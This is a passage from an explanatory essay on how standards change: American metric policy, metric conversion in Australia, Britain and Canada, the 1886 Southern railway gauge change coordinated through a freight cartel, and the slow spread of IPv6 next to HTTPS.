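If enough people are in that position, the country may gain nothing by switching, and its delay is not excess inertia. GAO's 1978 survey gives this view some support. Fewer than 5% of the large companies that replied thought measurement units did much to deter trade, and foreign firms changed the sizes of their products for the American market when they needed to. Shoppers comparing prices might gain more from labels showing the price per ounce than from new package sizes. Anyone who benefits from metric units can already use them, and everyone else avoids the cost of changing. Carver favoured conversion but conceded that the use of two systems might have become stable, because industry thought the temporary costs of finishing the change exceeded the benefits.

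Carver answered that firms do not notice what the dual system costs them. They keep two sets of tools and parts and repeatedly convert between units, but their accounts do not show this as a separate expense. Although GAO had doubts about conversion, it also considered a long period with two systems inefficient and confusing, and thought that one should predominate.

Teaching both systems in schools may be a larger cost. Phelps (1996), in *Education System Benefits of U.S. Metric Conversion*, compared three plans for conversion and estimated that the best was for schools to stop teaching inches and pounds altogether. The net benefit, mostly from saved class time, appeared to be many times the expected cost of converting every highway sign. But schools could safely drop the old units only if pupils no longer needed them outside the classroom, so the saving depends on converting much of daily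 life. The saving would also go mainly to future pupils, while today's adults would have to relearn their units, as trained typists would have to relearn typing on a new keyboard.

The estimates do not show whether the country as a whole would gain from converting. The case against converting is strongest for road signs and kitchen measures, which have little to do with trade. It is weaker for manufactured parts, where a second set of sizes is a continuing expense and where companies have done most of the converting.

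Federal law still both favours and restricts metric use. The 1975 act, as amended through December 2021, names the metric system as preferred for trade and commerce and requires agencies to use it by the end of 1992, with the same exceptions as before. It also keeps the restrictions on metric concrete blocks and light fixtures and still provides for a 17-member Metric Board, more than 40 years after the Board closed. As of 2026, no federal law sets a date for general conversion. Road signs show miles, television forecasts use Fahrenheit, and supermarkets sell soft drinks by the litre and milk by the gallon.

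## Metric conversion in Australia, Britain and Canada

Australia, Britain and Canada used nearly the same feet, pounds and miles as the United States, and between 1965 and 1971 all three set out to replace them. Each government promised that the change would be mainly voluntary and appointed a board to plan it with industry. Within about fifteen years, Australia had converted almost completely. By then Britain had stopped before converting its greengrocers and roads, and Canada had converted its roads and petrol pumps but no longer punished shops for selling by the pound.

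### Australia

In 1967 the Australian Senate appointed an all-party committee, which heard 141 witnesses and unanimously recommended an early change to metric units. According to the Victorian Year Book's *Metric Conversion for Australia* (1974), about 70% of the country's exports went to countries that used metric units or were converting to them. The Metric Conversion Act of 1970 aimed to make metric "the sole system of measurement", a much firmer goal than the "increasing use" that the US Congress chose five years later. The act contained no penalties, and the government described the change as predominantly voluntary, but in practice industries could choose only when and how to convert.

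The Metric Conversion Board had 13 members and left most of the planning to the people who would have to convert. By June 1971 more than 600 of them sat on its committees. Reid (2004), in *Metrication of Australia*, notes that each industry nominated members senior enough to make decisions without seeking approval. Each sector's committee drafted a programme, sent it to those it might affect, then revised and published it. The key step in each programme had a target date, known as an M-day, and the Board coordinated the dates of related industries. A firm that knew the date did not have to move first and hope that its suppliers and rivals would follow. The US Metric Board could not advocate conversion and had no such goal to plan towards.

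The Australian board also avoided showing both units together, because it thought people learned metric units only by having to use them. The UK Metric Association's *Australian experience* includes part of the board's final report and a notice from the weather bureau, which dropped Fahrenheit on 1 September 1972. The bureau reasoned that the public would find Celsius hard to learn if forecasts gave both scales every day.

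Australia began converting its road signs on 1 July 1974. Crews had already put up covered metric signs beside the old ones, and within a month they uncovered the new signs and removed almost all the old ones. Metric Views' *50 years of metric road signs in Australia* (2024) adds that car makers had been fitting dual speedometers for about a year. The publicity campaign cost A$200,000, and the Board distributed 2.5 million pamphlets. Opponents had predicted slaughter on the roads, but this did not happen. Drivers faced mixed signs for only a month, whereas routine replacement in the United States would have taken years.

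Shops were harder to convert. Voluntary programmes for retailers failed in all three states that tried them. Britain's Metrication Board (1980), which reviewed other countries' progress in its final report, attributed these failures to confused customers and to the trade that converted shops lost. State governments then made metric units compulsory for weighed food and for goods sold by length or area, and by 1979 most had banned the old units in these trades. Reid reports that some food retailers had to be fined. The Australian board concluded that compulsion had produced "orderly trading almost overnight". It was judging its own work, but the voluntary attempts had failed in the same trades only a few years earlier.

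Most of this compulsion came from amending existing laws. The blogger Sven, in *And now for something completely different*, quotes Kevin Wilks's official history, which describes governments replacing imperial units with metric ones in acts and regulations. A 1975 New South Wales bill let the state's governor set a separate starting date for each amendment. Parliament could therefore approve a list of changes at once, and the government could withdraw each old unit when the trade concerned was ready.

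The government went too far in 1978, when it restricted imports of tape measures and other instruments marked in feet and inches. Many people who used them at home thought this needlessly repressive, and the government withdrew the rules after some members of parliament objected.

The Board spent just under A$6 million over 11 years, and the federal government gave the states another A$10 million. Nobody has added up what private firms spent. Opponents put the cost of conversion at A$2.5 billion, or A$179 a person. Wilks thought that even if this figure was right, it was small compared with the benefits. The Board considered the country more than 90% metric by 1981. International aviation, precision engineering and property advertising were among the fields that had converted little by 1979.

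### Britain

British industry asked for metric conversion in 1965, when the Federation of British Industries told the government that a large majority of its members favoured metric units. The government hoped that most of industry would convert by 1975. The Metrication Board, appointed in 1969, could only advise. Its terms of reference did not let it campaign for the metric system, and it complained that successive governments had not made the case either.

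Engineering firms agreed on a target of 75% metric production by the end of 1975. In 1980 the Board reported early results from a survey of more than 800 firms. They suggested that over half of production was still imperial, even though firms could have recovered the capital cost of converting in less than two years. Industry leaders said the pace of conversion depended on other sectors, especially shops, and some small firms had trouble buying metals at an economic price. If the survey was right, the delay was excess inertia, since nothing ensured that a firm's suppliers and customers would keep to the target date.

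In February 1975 British retailers of fabrics and floor coverings began a voluntary change to metric, but some did not take part. Some of those that had converted said they were losing sales, and they went back to imperial units or showed both. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so meat at 50p a pound costs about £1.10 a kilogram, and a butcher who keeps to pounds looks cheaper than one who has changed. A hold-out, meaning a party that declines a standard its rivals have adopted, therefore gained when its rivals converted. Social dilemmas create the same incentive, but this may not have been a true one, since British retailers saw no commercial advantage in going metric even if they all did it together.

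But they were prepared to change if the law made everyone do so. After a 1976 act allowed the government to set legal cut-off dates, the Board negotiated programmes that would have converted the remaining shops by the end of 1981. The Labour government laid the necessary orders before Parliament in March 1978 but withdrew them in May. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, the government cited concern about penalties for retailers. It asked the Board to look for a voluntary solution instead. The Board consulted about a hundred organisations and found none in the retail trade that would recommend one.

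In November 1979 the new Conservative government announced that it planned no more compulsory orders of this kind (Hansard, 1979), and it let the Board lapse the following April. The slow-down after 1979 continued a retreat that Labour had begun.

Packaged foods had fared better because earlier orders had set legal dates for many of them, with the manufacturers' agreement. By the start of 1980, metric packs made up over 95% of basic packaged foods by value. In August 1979, while butter, margarine and instant coffee were changing, the Board and nine local authorities received 19,500 enquiries, of which only 38 were complaints about metrication.

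Petrol needed no such order at first. As in the United States, converting pumps to litres was generally cheaper than altering them for higher prices per gallon. The major oil companies agreed to change during a common period, and drivers have bought petrol by the litre since the early 1980s.

European law set the final dates for shops. In Hansard (1980), a minister had described Britain's European obligations as "purely permissive", but a later directive required metric units in most retail sales. British regulations applied this requirement to packaged goods of varying weight, such as cheese and meat, from October 1995, and to loose goods from January 2000. By July 1999, over 90% of consumer goods sold by weight or measure were already in metric units, according to Hansard (1999). The law was finishing a long transition, about twenty years after shopkeepers had offered to accept legal dates.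 Even then, the UK Metric Association's *Retailing* complains that some local authorities seemed to ignore market traders who openly defied the law.

Britain's roads did not go metric, even though no competition between shopkeepers stood in the way. In 1969 the government announced metric speed limits for 1973, a year ahead of Australia, but the plan was shelved indefinitely after the change of government in 1970, according to Metric Views' *M-days in Australia* (2019). As of 2026 British road signs still give distances in miles and yards, pubs must sell draught beer by the pint or fractions of it, and dairies may sell milk in returnable bottles by the pint. No reliable total exists for the cost of conversion. The Metrication Board thought that no country had calculated one, though it passed on an estimate that makers and stockists of fasteners alone had £40 million tied up in duplicate stocks.

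### Canada

Canada's government said in a 1970 white paper that it was not considering a law to require general use of metric units. It then set up a commission that oversaw more than 100 sector committees, according to *Measuring Change* (Canada's History). A 1976 act allowed compulsory cut-off dates, but the commission wanted them only as a "clean-up action" in markets that were already mainly metric (Metric Commission Canada, 1980).

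Canada's provinces controlled the roads, and their highway ministers decided at a meeting in 1973 to convert the signs to metric. The change came in September 1977. A University of Guelph researcher measured traffic speeds by radar at four places and found that drivers were a little cautious on the first day but returned to their old speeds within two weeks (Metric Commission Canada, 1984).

For petrol, the Government of Canada's *Weights and Measures Regulations* allowed gallons until the end of 1978, either unit for the next two years, and only litres from 1981, with an exemption for small rural stations. After five years of planning, grocers asked unanimously for regulations of their own, with the support of the main consumers' association. In December 1979 the government postponed their programme for at least a year. The eventual rules, which the Government of Canada still publishes,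 divided the country into areas with separate dates, mostly in 1982 and 1983, so shops competing for the same customers would change together. In Mississauga, for example, food shops had to stop selling by the pound on 30 April 1982, though they could still advertise a price per pound beside a more prominent metric one.

Retailers, unlike their customers, had asked for compulsion. Parliamentum's *A Presentation Comparing Metrication in Australia and Canada* (2026), a commentary hostile to Pierre Trudeau's Liberal government, attributes much of the anger to the broken promise of 1970. More than three dozen Conservative members of parliament championed petitions and opened a "freedom to measure" petrol station that sold fuel by the litre or the gallon, according to CKPG Today's *Happy Birthday, Celsius! Canada marks 50 years of metric-Imperial measurements*. A photograph in the Toronto Star's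 *Defiant owner* (1983) shows station owner Jack Halpert cutting off the seals that federal officials had put on his gallon pumps.

In November 1983 an Ontario judge dismissed charges against two petrol station owners, ruling that the metric regulations violated Canada's Charter of Rights. The government appealed, but in the meantime it suspended enforcement for petrol, home furnishings and weighed food.

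The four largest oil companies refused to return to gallons. Imperial Oil had spent about $10 million converting 4,000 stations, and a spokesman for Gulf said that customers cared about the price of petrol, not the unit. The litre pumps already installed now kept petrol metric without enforcement. But food shops began to return to pounds within months. Almost all grocers had converted their scales too, but a price per pound still looked lower on a poster than a price per kilogram. A supermarket representative told a meeting in April 1984 that he had seen shops switching back in 25 cities, according to Metric Commission Canada's May newsletter. The June issue reported that the Retail Council, the shops' association, had pleaded with the government to act quickly and keep the trade "metric only".

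An appeal court later upheld the regulations, but in January 1985 Brian Mulroney's Conservative government dropped the penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *Canada Relaxes Metric Policy* reported that shops would only have to show "a reasonable metric presence". Governments had paid for the road signs, but retailers had to pay for scales and pumps. Canadians still commonly give their height in feet and their weight in pounds, and many bake with cups.

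### What dates and law added

The three countries differed most in the trades and public services that ordinary people used every day.

| | Australia | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | changed in July 1974 | planned for 1973, never changed | changed in September 1977 |
| Petrol | metric by 1979 | changed in the early 1980s by agreement | litres compulsory from 1981 |
| Weighed food | compulsory in most states by 1979 | compulsory from 2000 | compulsory by area from 1982, penalties dropped in 1985 |

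Trade explains part of the pattern. Canada's largest customer was the United States, and Bill Domm, the Conservatives' chief critic of the policy, argued that Canada could not afford to go ahead alone. Australia was selling more and more to Japan and other metric countries. But over half of Britain's exports went to metric countries in 1965, and Britain still fell behind Australia. Trade also has little to do with speed limits, which Canada converted even though the United States did not.

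All three countries have parliamentary governments, in which a cabinet with a majority can usually set a conversion date without the separate consent that an American president needs from Congress. A later government can cancel the date just as easily, as happened with Britain's road signs. Unlike Britain and Canada, Australia had agreement between its parties. Parliamentum recounts the political scientist Patrick Desjardins's argument that a centre-right government began Australia's conversion and Labor continued it, while elections in 1979 and 1980 disrupted Canada's.

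The size of the home market matters too. An American manufacturer can prosper without selling abroad. This was harder for an Australian manufacturer, whose home market had about 14 million people. Canada's home market was also small, but its manufacturers were next door to the United States, a very large market that used inches and pounds. These are too few countries to separate the effects of market size, trade and party politics.

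Comparisons within a country avoid much of the difficulty of comparing countries, because the trade partners and political system stay the same. Australian shops failed to convert voluntarily, then converted when the law required it. British packaged foods changed on dates set by law, while loose foods, which had no legal dates, did not change. Governments mostly imposed dates on trades that had already accepted them, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the law. The law mainly assured willing shops that they would not lose customers to hold-outs, which a published date alone could not do.

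That assurance could work before any penalty applied. New Zealand's retailers also asked the government to make conversion compulsory, and it banned the old units from 30 June 1979. The Metrication Board reported that most shops there had stopped using them before the deadline.

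## The railway gauge change of 1886 in the American South

On 31 May and 1 June 1886, railways in the American South narrowed about 13,000 miles of track by three inches so that trains from the rest of the country could run on it. No law required them to keep to a common date, and many of the companies competed for the same freight.

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. The first American lines served local needs, and their builders saw little reason to match a line several states away. Douglas Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to engineers who visited England and copied the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. Others came home with only a rough idea of a suitable width, and some chose five feet partly because it was a round number. New lines nearly always matched their neighbours,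 so five feet spread across most of the South. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge.

Most other regions had converted to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches by the early 1880s. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) calculated that only 29% of southern mileage was compatible with that standard in 1885, compared with at least 94% in the Northeast and Midwest.

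Railways moved freight cars between gauges by lifting each one with a steam hoist and swapping its wheel assemblies for a set of the other width. This took only a few minutes per car, but it required yards full of spare wheels, and the mismatched cars had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific spent about $33,000 on these exchanges in 1885, or 21% of its net income, not counting delays or lost business.

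Two railways linking the Midwest to the South converted before the others. The Illinois Central converted its southern lines in the early 1880s, and the Mobile & Ohio followed in 1885. Their trains could then cross the border without the stop that their competitors' trains had to make.

### Choosing a date and a width

In July 1885, at the annual convention of the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel that set freight rates, the railways decided to convert in 1886. According to *The Days They Changed the Gauge* (1966), an article in a railway company's magazine, the Southern Time Convention, where railways coordinated their timetables, agreed in October to hold a meeting on the details.

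Some preparation may have begun before either gathering. The Western & Atlantic's master machinist recalled in The Great Kennesaw Route Gazette that in about June 1885 his superintendent had told him to prepare the engines for a gauge change a year later. If he remembered correctly, at least one railway expected the change at roughly that time before the cartel's convention.

Operating officers met in Atlanta on 2 and 3 February 1886. They set the two days for the change, allowed branch lines to change earlier or later by arrangement with their neighbours, and assigned committees to plan transport, track and machinery. They chose a width of 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch more than the usual standard, because the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection, used it and because they expected a smaller change to make the rolling stock cheaper to alter. Cars built for either width could run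 on the other.

John Gault, general manager of the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, asked the meeting to reconsider and settle the matter for good, calling 4 feet 9 inches "only a partial correction of the mistake". The others went ahead with it, and the railways later removed the remaining half inch during ordinary track maintenance. Because the two widths were interchangeable in practice, no railway had much reason to hold out for the one it preferred. Farrell and Simcoe would expect a meeting to be enough under those conditions.

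### The work

C. H. Hudson, who worked on the East Tennessee, Virginia & Georgia system, described the preparations in an 1887 paper reprinted in Scientific American. Crews planned to leave one rail in place and move the other inwards. Beforehand they trimmed the wooden ties and drove new spikes three inches inside the rail they planned to move, so that on the day they could push it against them. They also pulled out about two in three of the old inside spikes, leaving enough to hold the rail until the change.

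The rolling stock took longer. Workshops cut back the axles so each wheel could sit an inch and a half further in, then pressed the wheels into place. Hudson's company did this to nearly 27,000 wheels and burst only 202. On many locomotives, workers had to fit new wheel centres or move the steel tyres by heating them with a ring of small gas or oil flames. A railway did not have to finish all of this by June. The Western & Atlantic, for example, had 37 engines ready and 14 still to alter.

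Hudson's system rehearsed the change on 20 April, using about 100 miles of lightly used track in Alabama and Mississippi. This line met the converted Mobile & Ohio at one end, so the trial only moved the break in gauge to the other end. Gangs of 24 to 26 men each took a section of about eight miles. One gang changed five miles in just over five hours, but the men slowed after five or six miles. Hudson concluded that sections of about that length worked best. Managers and foremen from other divisions came to watch and help, and again when the company converted another 200 miles a week before the main change.

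Railways stopped taking freight from connecting lines two days before the change and parked their cars at agreed points. Work generally began at 3:30 in the morning. Neighbouring gangs started from the same place and worked in opposite directions until each met the next gang coming toward it. A work train followed with 20 to 25 more men to help any gang that had fallen behind. No ordinary train could use the track until the work train had passed.

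The Western & Atlantic worked through the night instead. Its last five-foot train left Chattanooga at about 1:30 in the afternoon of 31 May, carrying flags to signal each crew to start work once the train had passed. By ten the next morning, 436 men had converted the 138 miles to Atlanta, with help from the crews of two smaller railways.

Hudson's company paid each man $1.50 however long the work took. Some other lines offered prizes to the gangs that finished first, and their men tended to pull too many spikes beforehand and drive too few afterwards. These gangs reported finishing early, but their track was not yet safe.

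Passenger trains on Hudson's system were running by late morning, and freight across the South stopped for about three days. Hudson estimated that the whole change involved 14,500 miles of track (apparently including sidings), 1,800 locomotives, and 45,000 cars. It cost about $1.33 million, split almost evenly between track and equipment, not counting replacement locomotives.

### Why competitors could agree

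Fairly few companies mattered. Two systems, the Louisville & Nashville and Hudson's own, had about a quarter of the track that changed gauge. The companies also depended on each other, because freight for the interior usually passed over several railways, which shared the revenue.

Gross models this with two connected railways, an outer line that begins at the northern border and an inner line that continues from its far end. If only the outer line converts, the break in gauge moves to the junction between them. If only the inner line converts, its freight from the North crosses two breaks. The numbers below are invented but meet the model's conditions. Conversion costs each line 2.

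| Net gain compared with no change | outer line | inner line |
|---|---|---|
| only the outer line converts | −1 | 0 |
| only the inner line converts | −1 | −3 |
| both convert | 3 | 1 |

The two lines face a coordination problem, which a reliable common date solves. A southern line that kept the old gauge after 1 June would have had a break of gauge with its southern neighbours as well as with the North. Gross suggests that the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio could convert first because the markets they served directly may have been large enough to make converting alone worthwhile.

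Competition between parallel routes can remove the railways' incentive to convert. Suppose two routes offer the same service to the same city and undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of carriage. If both convert, the savings go to their customers, and neither route can recover what it spent on the conversion. Both railways would be worse off than if neither had converted, so assurances about each other's plans would not give them a reason to convert, however much their customers stood to gain. A cartel that holds prices up lets the railways keep the savings.

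The southern cartel was good at keeping prices up. Railways and steamship lines formed it in 1875 after a series of price wars, and it included nearly all the region's major carriers. On each contested route, it gave every member a fixed share of the traffic. A member that carried more than its share had to hand over the extra revenue, less an allowance for the cost of carriage. When members refused to pay, the cartel began collecting 20% of revenue at the time of shipment. It placed agents in stations to record daily traffic, sent inspectors to check how members weighed and classified freight, and audited their accounts.

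Cartel members refused to exchange through traffic with any railway that stayed out, and they answered price cuts with ruinously low rates until the offender gave in. Gross does not report that they used either threat to enforce the gauge change. The cartel may have mattered more for the habits its members had formed over a decade of meeting, exchanging figures and settling disputes. In laboratory experiments, too, players coordinated better when they played repeatedly with the same partner.

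### What happened to freight and prices

Gross used the cartel's records to measure the effects of the change. They cover merchandise shipments on 52 routes, from Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore to 13 destinations in Georgia and Alabama, for three years before the change and four years after. By luck, the cartel's accounting year ended on 31 May 1886.

Freight could travel all the way by rail, or by steamship to a southern port and then inland by rail. The sea route avoided the break in gauge, so Gross compared rail with steamship traffic on the same routes before and after the change. Steamships were an imperfect comparison group because they could lose customers to the railways, so Gross also compared short routes with long ones. Changing a car's wheels cost the same regardless of distance, so removing that cost should have mattered most on short journeys.

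After the gauge change, rail's share of the freight rose from 40% to 56% on the shortest quarter of the routes. On the longest quarter it went from 23% to 19%, a difference small enough to be chance. Gross estimated that on the shortest route, about 500 miles, rail traffic grew by 50% and steamship traffic fell by 30%, and that the effect faded out at 700 to 750 miles. Rail and steamship traffic had not diverged significantly in the years before the change.

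Congress banned traffic pools in February 1887, which may have freed railways to take more than their old shares of traffic, but this would not easily explain why the shift occurred only on the shorter routes.

The change did not noticeably increase total freight, which grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. It did not lower prices either. Gross found published rates for 36 of the routes, and between March 1886 and July 1887 the only changes were small increases on two of them. The cartel's rates had been nearly constant since April 1884, and the gauge change did not alter that. Rate changes needed the unanimous agreement of the cartel's members, including steamship lines, which had saved nothing from the gauge change and were losing traffic.

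Investors expected the railways at the border to profit. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville had gained 17 percentage points more than expected from the general movement of railway shares. Shares in the Richmond & Danville followed a similar pattern, but those of railways further inside the South did not. This evidence is thin because only two of the border railways were listed in New York, but it is consistent with unchanged prices and lower costs.

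Gross concludes that the cartel probably helped bring about the change but also kept most of the benefit from reaching customers. In the model, a cartel lowers its price by only a quarter of the cost saved on each ton, and may not lower it at all if changing prices is troublesome. Competition would have raised total shipments by up to twice as much, depending on how readily customers switched between rail and sea. These results are theoretical because there was no comparable group of southern railways without a cartel. Gross also allows that total freight might have grown later, or that customers cared about the gauge when choosing between rail and ship but not when deciding whether to send goods at all. Customers who switched to rail at the same price presumably gained from better service.

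### Whether the change needed a cartel

The evidence that the railways needed a forum to coordinate the change is stronger than the evidence that they needed to fix prices. The Time Convention could have arranged the date and the new gauge. Two railways outside the cartel had already converted, and companies elsewhere in North America had changed the gauge of more than 10,000 miles of track during the 1870s. Gross accepts that the South might eventually have converted without collusion, though perhaps later, more slowly or in smaller pieces.

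The expense was small enough to recover without a lasting cartel. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific spent about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks in gauge, so it needed to keep the savings for less than two years. It could not have done so under the fiercest price competition, but a merger, or competition a little milder than in the model, might have let it keep them long enough.

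The cartel's members already trusted each other to keep agreements, and customers paid for that trust through higher freight rates. After the 1887 ban on pooling, the cartel used fines to hold its prices. The Sherman Act of 1890 then prohibited agreements in restraint of trade, and by 1897 the cartel had dissolved. Competitors who want to change a standard together can still agree on a date, as long as they don't agree on prices, but the fear of being accused of collusion can keep them from meeting at all. AI developers also face this difficulty when they discuss common safety rules.

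## IPv6 and HTTPS: two internet transitions without a general law

IPv6 and HTTPS are standards for sending data over the internet. Engineers had designed both by the end of 1995, and both have spread mostly without laws requiring network operators or website owners to adopt them. Nearly every web page people open today uses HTTPS, but IPv6 took until 2026 to reach half of Google's users. The southern railways agreed on a date in a meeting, but the internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, far too many to do the same.

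### Longer addresses

A device on the internet needs an address so that other devices can send data to it. In IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in use since 1983, addresses are 32 binary digits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, fewer than one for each person alive. IPv6 addresses are 128 binary digits long, which allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion. A device with only an IPv4 address cannot exchange data directly with one that has only an IPv6 address. Engineers looked early on for a protocol that could incorporate IPv4 unchanged but found no workable one, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), an article from APNIC, the body that hands out internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific.

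The first IPv6 specification appeared in December 1995 and a revised one in December 1998, according to *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter*, a talk about ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network (Monga and Buraglio, 2026). The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. At World IPv6 Launch on 6 June 2012, large websites, internet providers and equipment makers switched IPv6 on permanently. Fewer than 1% of Google's users connected to it over IPv6 at the time.

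*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reported that Google's IPv6 figure first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. APNIC's estimate that April was 42%. APNIC tests users through online advertisements and weights each country by its number of internet users. It suggests treating the two figures as the ends of a likely range. A reader commenting on APNIC's article noted that both series have risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace, Google's figure would reach 80% in about 2035.

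Some countries are well ahead in IPv6 adoption. India was above 77% in APNIC's data in October 2025, and Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* reports that Brazil has reached 60%, also based on APNIC's data.

People who have IPv6 still use IPv4 for much of their traffic. In China, where the state plans the transition, 77% of internet users were active on IPv6 in December 2025, according to *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (Gong, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Yet IPv6 carried only about 35% of the country's traffic the following June. *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), an email from the network engineer Randy Bush to African network operators, objects that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube and points to a large exchange in Seattle where IPv6 made up about 10% of traffic. The Seattle figure probably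 understates IPv6 use, because the big video and content companies, which have IPv6, store copies of their content inside internet providers' networks. A film may cross an exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers from a stored copy.

### Why networks could wait

An operator that adds IPv6 must keep IPv4 while some of the websites its customers visit have only IPv4 addresses, and a website must keep it while some of its visitors have only IPv4. Both therefore run the two protocols side by side, an arrangement called dual stack, and have two sets of connections to secure and repair. Most of the savings come only when they can switch IPv4 off, which is a coordination problem because it depends on everyone they exchange data with. Meanwhile, each operator can put off the expense of adding IPv6.

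Running both IPv4 and IPv6 also hides faults. If a device with both kinds of address cannot connect over IPv6, it falls back on IPv4 and its owner notices nothing. Monga and Buraglio complain that broken IPv6 connections can therefore go unrepaired.

Network address translation (NAT) let operators put off the expense by allowing many devices to share one IPv4 address. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address that works only inside the house. When a laptop requests a page, the router replaces the private address with the household's public one, records which device made the request, and passes the reply back to it. Internet providers can do the same on a larger scale, so that many households share an address. The main drawback is that a device outside cannot easily start a connection to one behind the router, so games, video calls and home cameras often need a server in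 between.

Without NAT, a growing network would have had to find a new public address for every device or move to IPv6. NAT acts as a converter. In a formal analysis of converters, Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that markets often choose badly without them but that they "can actually make matters worse". One reason is that a converter lowers the cost of waiting for the party that waits, while others bear part of that cost. The invented figures below show how this can happen with two networks.

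| Cost to a network that... | if the other moves to IPv6 | if the other stays on IPv4 |
|---|---|---|
| moves to IPv6 | 6 | 9 |
| stays on IPv4 without NAT | 10 | 13 |
| stays on IPv4 with NAT | 4 | 7 |

Each network pays 3 more when the other stays, because it has to keep dealing with old and shared addresses. Without NAT, moving is cheaper whatever the other network does, so both move and each pays 6. NAT makes staying cheaper whatever the other does, so both stay and each pays 7. This is a social dilemma because each network saves money by staying, but both end up paying more than they would without NAT.

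The result depends on how much extra cost each network imposes on the other by keeping IPv4. If that cost were 1 instead of 3, both staying would cost each network 5, and keeping IPv4 would be the right choice for the two together. People disagree about whether IPv6 is late largely because they disagree about the size of this cost. APNIC defends the operators, arguing that those who had invested heavily in IPv4 naturally wanted a return on it. But it also rejects the claim that IPv4 is "working fine", because modern IPv4 networks already depend on layers of translation that are no simpler to run than the alternatives.

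Farrell and Saloner also found that the only supplier of a technology may want to make conversion expensive. No company owns IPv4, so nobody could do this, and NAT became a standard feature of cheap home routers.

New operators had different reasons from old ones for adopting IPv6. A company starting a mobile network has few IPv4 addresses and no old equipment to protect. APNIC's leading example is the Indian operator Reliance Jio, which built on IPv6 from early on. Such a company can use another kind of converter that lets phones with only an IPv6 address reach websites that have only IPv4. Unlike ordinary NAT, which makes it cheaper to stay on IPv4, this converter makes it cheaper to move early. In China at the end of 2025, IPv6 carried 71% of mobile traffic and 32% of fixed-line traffic. Companies' internal networks have been the slowest to change, according to Monga and Buraglio. These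 networks already use private addresses, so a shortage of public ones hardly affects them.

### The American government's deadlines

In a 2005 memorandum, the US government told its agencies to enable IPv6 on their main networks by June 2008. In another memorandum in 2010, it told them to add IPv6 to public websites and email by the end of September 2012. CircleID's *Most U.S. Agencies Expected to Miss IPv6 Deadline* reported days before the 2012 deadline that only 11% of 1,498 government domains had working IPv6 and 54% showed no progress. Many agencies' public websites still lacked it five years later, according to CircleID's *Study Finds IPv6 Adoption Still Lagging in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2018).

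In November 2020 the White House budget office went further and asked agencies to start giving up IPv4. Its director's memorandum, *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Vought, 2020), called running both protocols "overly complex to maintain and unnecessary". It required each agency's plan to have at least 20% of its networked equipment operating in IPv6-only environments by the end of September 2023, 50% a year later and 80% by the end of September 2025.

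Agencies fell far short of this. In October 2022, the Department of Energy had the highest share of equipment on IPv6 alone, at about 1.2%, and the next department had less than 0.01% (DeMar and Buraglio, *US Government & FNAL IPv6 Update*, 2022). At the first deadline, the IRS had 28 IPv6-only devices out of more than 200,000. Its auditor, TIGTA, found that 18 of the 28 were offline because of communication problems and the other ten were in development or test systems (*The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements in Its Transition*, 2024). As of October 2025, after the last deadline, no agency had announced that it had reached 80%, according to *If Not Now, When?*, an HSToday commentary by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, who also admits that agencies faced little consequence for missing the target.

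The IRS told its auditor that dropping IPv4 would cut off taxpayers and partners who had only IPv4. ESnet also said that an agency has to keep IPv4 for any partner that has not moved to IPv6. The memorandum already let agencies keep IPv4 on their public-facing services while using only IPv6 internally. The IRS's partners therefore explain why its public servers ran both protocols, but they are a weaker excuse for keeping IPv4 on the rest of its equipment, where the obstacles were old software, too few trained staff, and cost. The Defense Department estimated that its transition alone would cost $558 million from 2023 to 2030, according to GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6*.

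ESnet did get the system it uses to control its network running on IPv6 alone, an effort it began before the 2020 memorandum. It owned the equipment at both ends of those connections and could press its suppliers to fix what failed. An agency communicating with the public controls only one end, much as the federal office that bought 1% of an industry's soap could not decide the size of the soap packets.

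Most of the IPv6 adoption on government websites came from their suppliers. *The State of IPv6 Across US Government*, a survey by the internet data company IPinfo, found IPv6 on 20.4% of the .gov domains it tracked across all levels of government. About 71% of the domains with IPv6 were served by Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors and turns IPv6 on by default. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* describes a similar pattern across the wider web, where more than half of measured website hosts now have IPv6.

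### How HTTPS spread

Browsers use HTTP to request web pages, and websites use it to send them. With plain HTTP, anyone who carries the data, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can read or change it. HTTPS encrypts the data and checks that the browser has reached the site named in its address bar. For that check, the site needs a certificate, a digital file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that the applicant controls the site's name.

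The browser maker Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s to protect payments, and for twenty years most sites used it only for passwords and card numbers, if at all. In 2014, roughly 30% of pages opened in Firefox were encrypted. In Chrome, according to Google, the share was 30% to 45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, and 95% to 99% by about 2020. It changed little over the next five years.

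A website could adopt HTTPS without waiting for any other site, because browsers already supported both HTTP and HTTPS. It could also automatically redirect visitors from its old HTTP addresses to the encrypted version. The main exception was pages that combined content from several sources. Browsers block unencrypted scripts on an encrypted page, so a newspaper that depended on advertising had to wait until its advertising suppliers could deliver ads over HTTPS.

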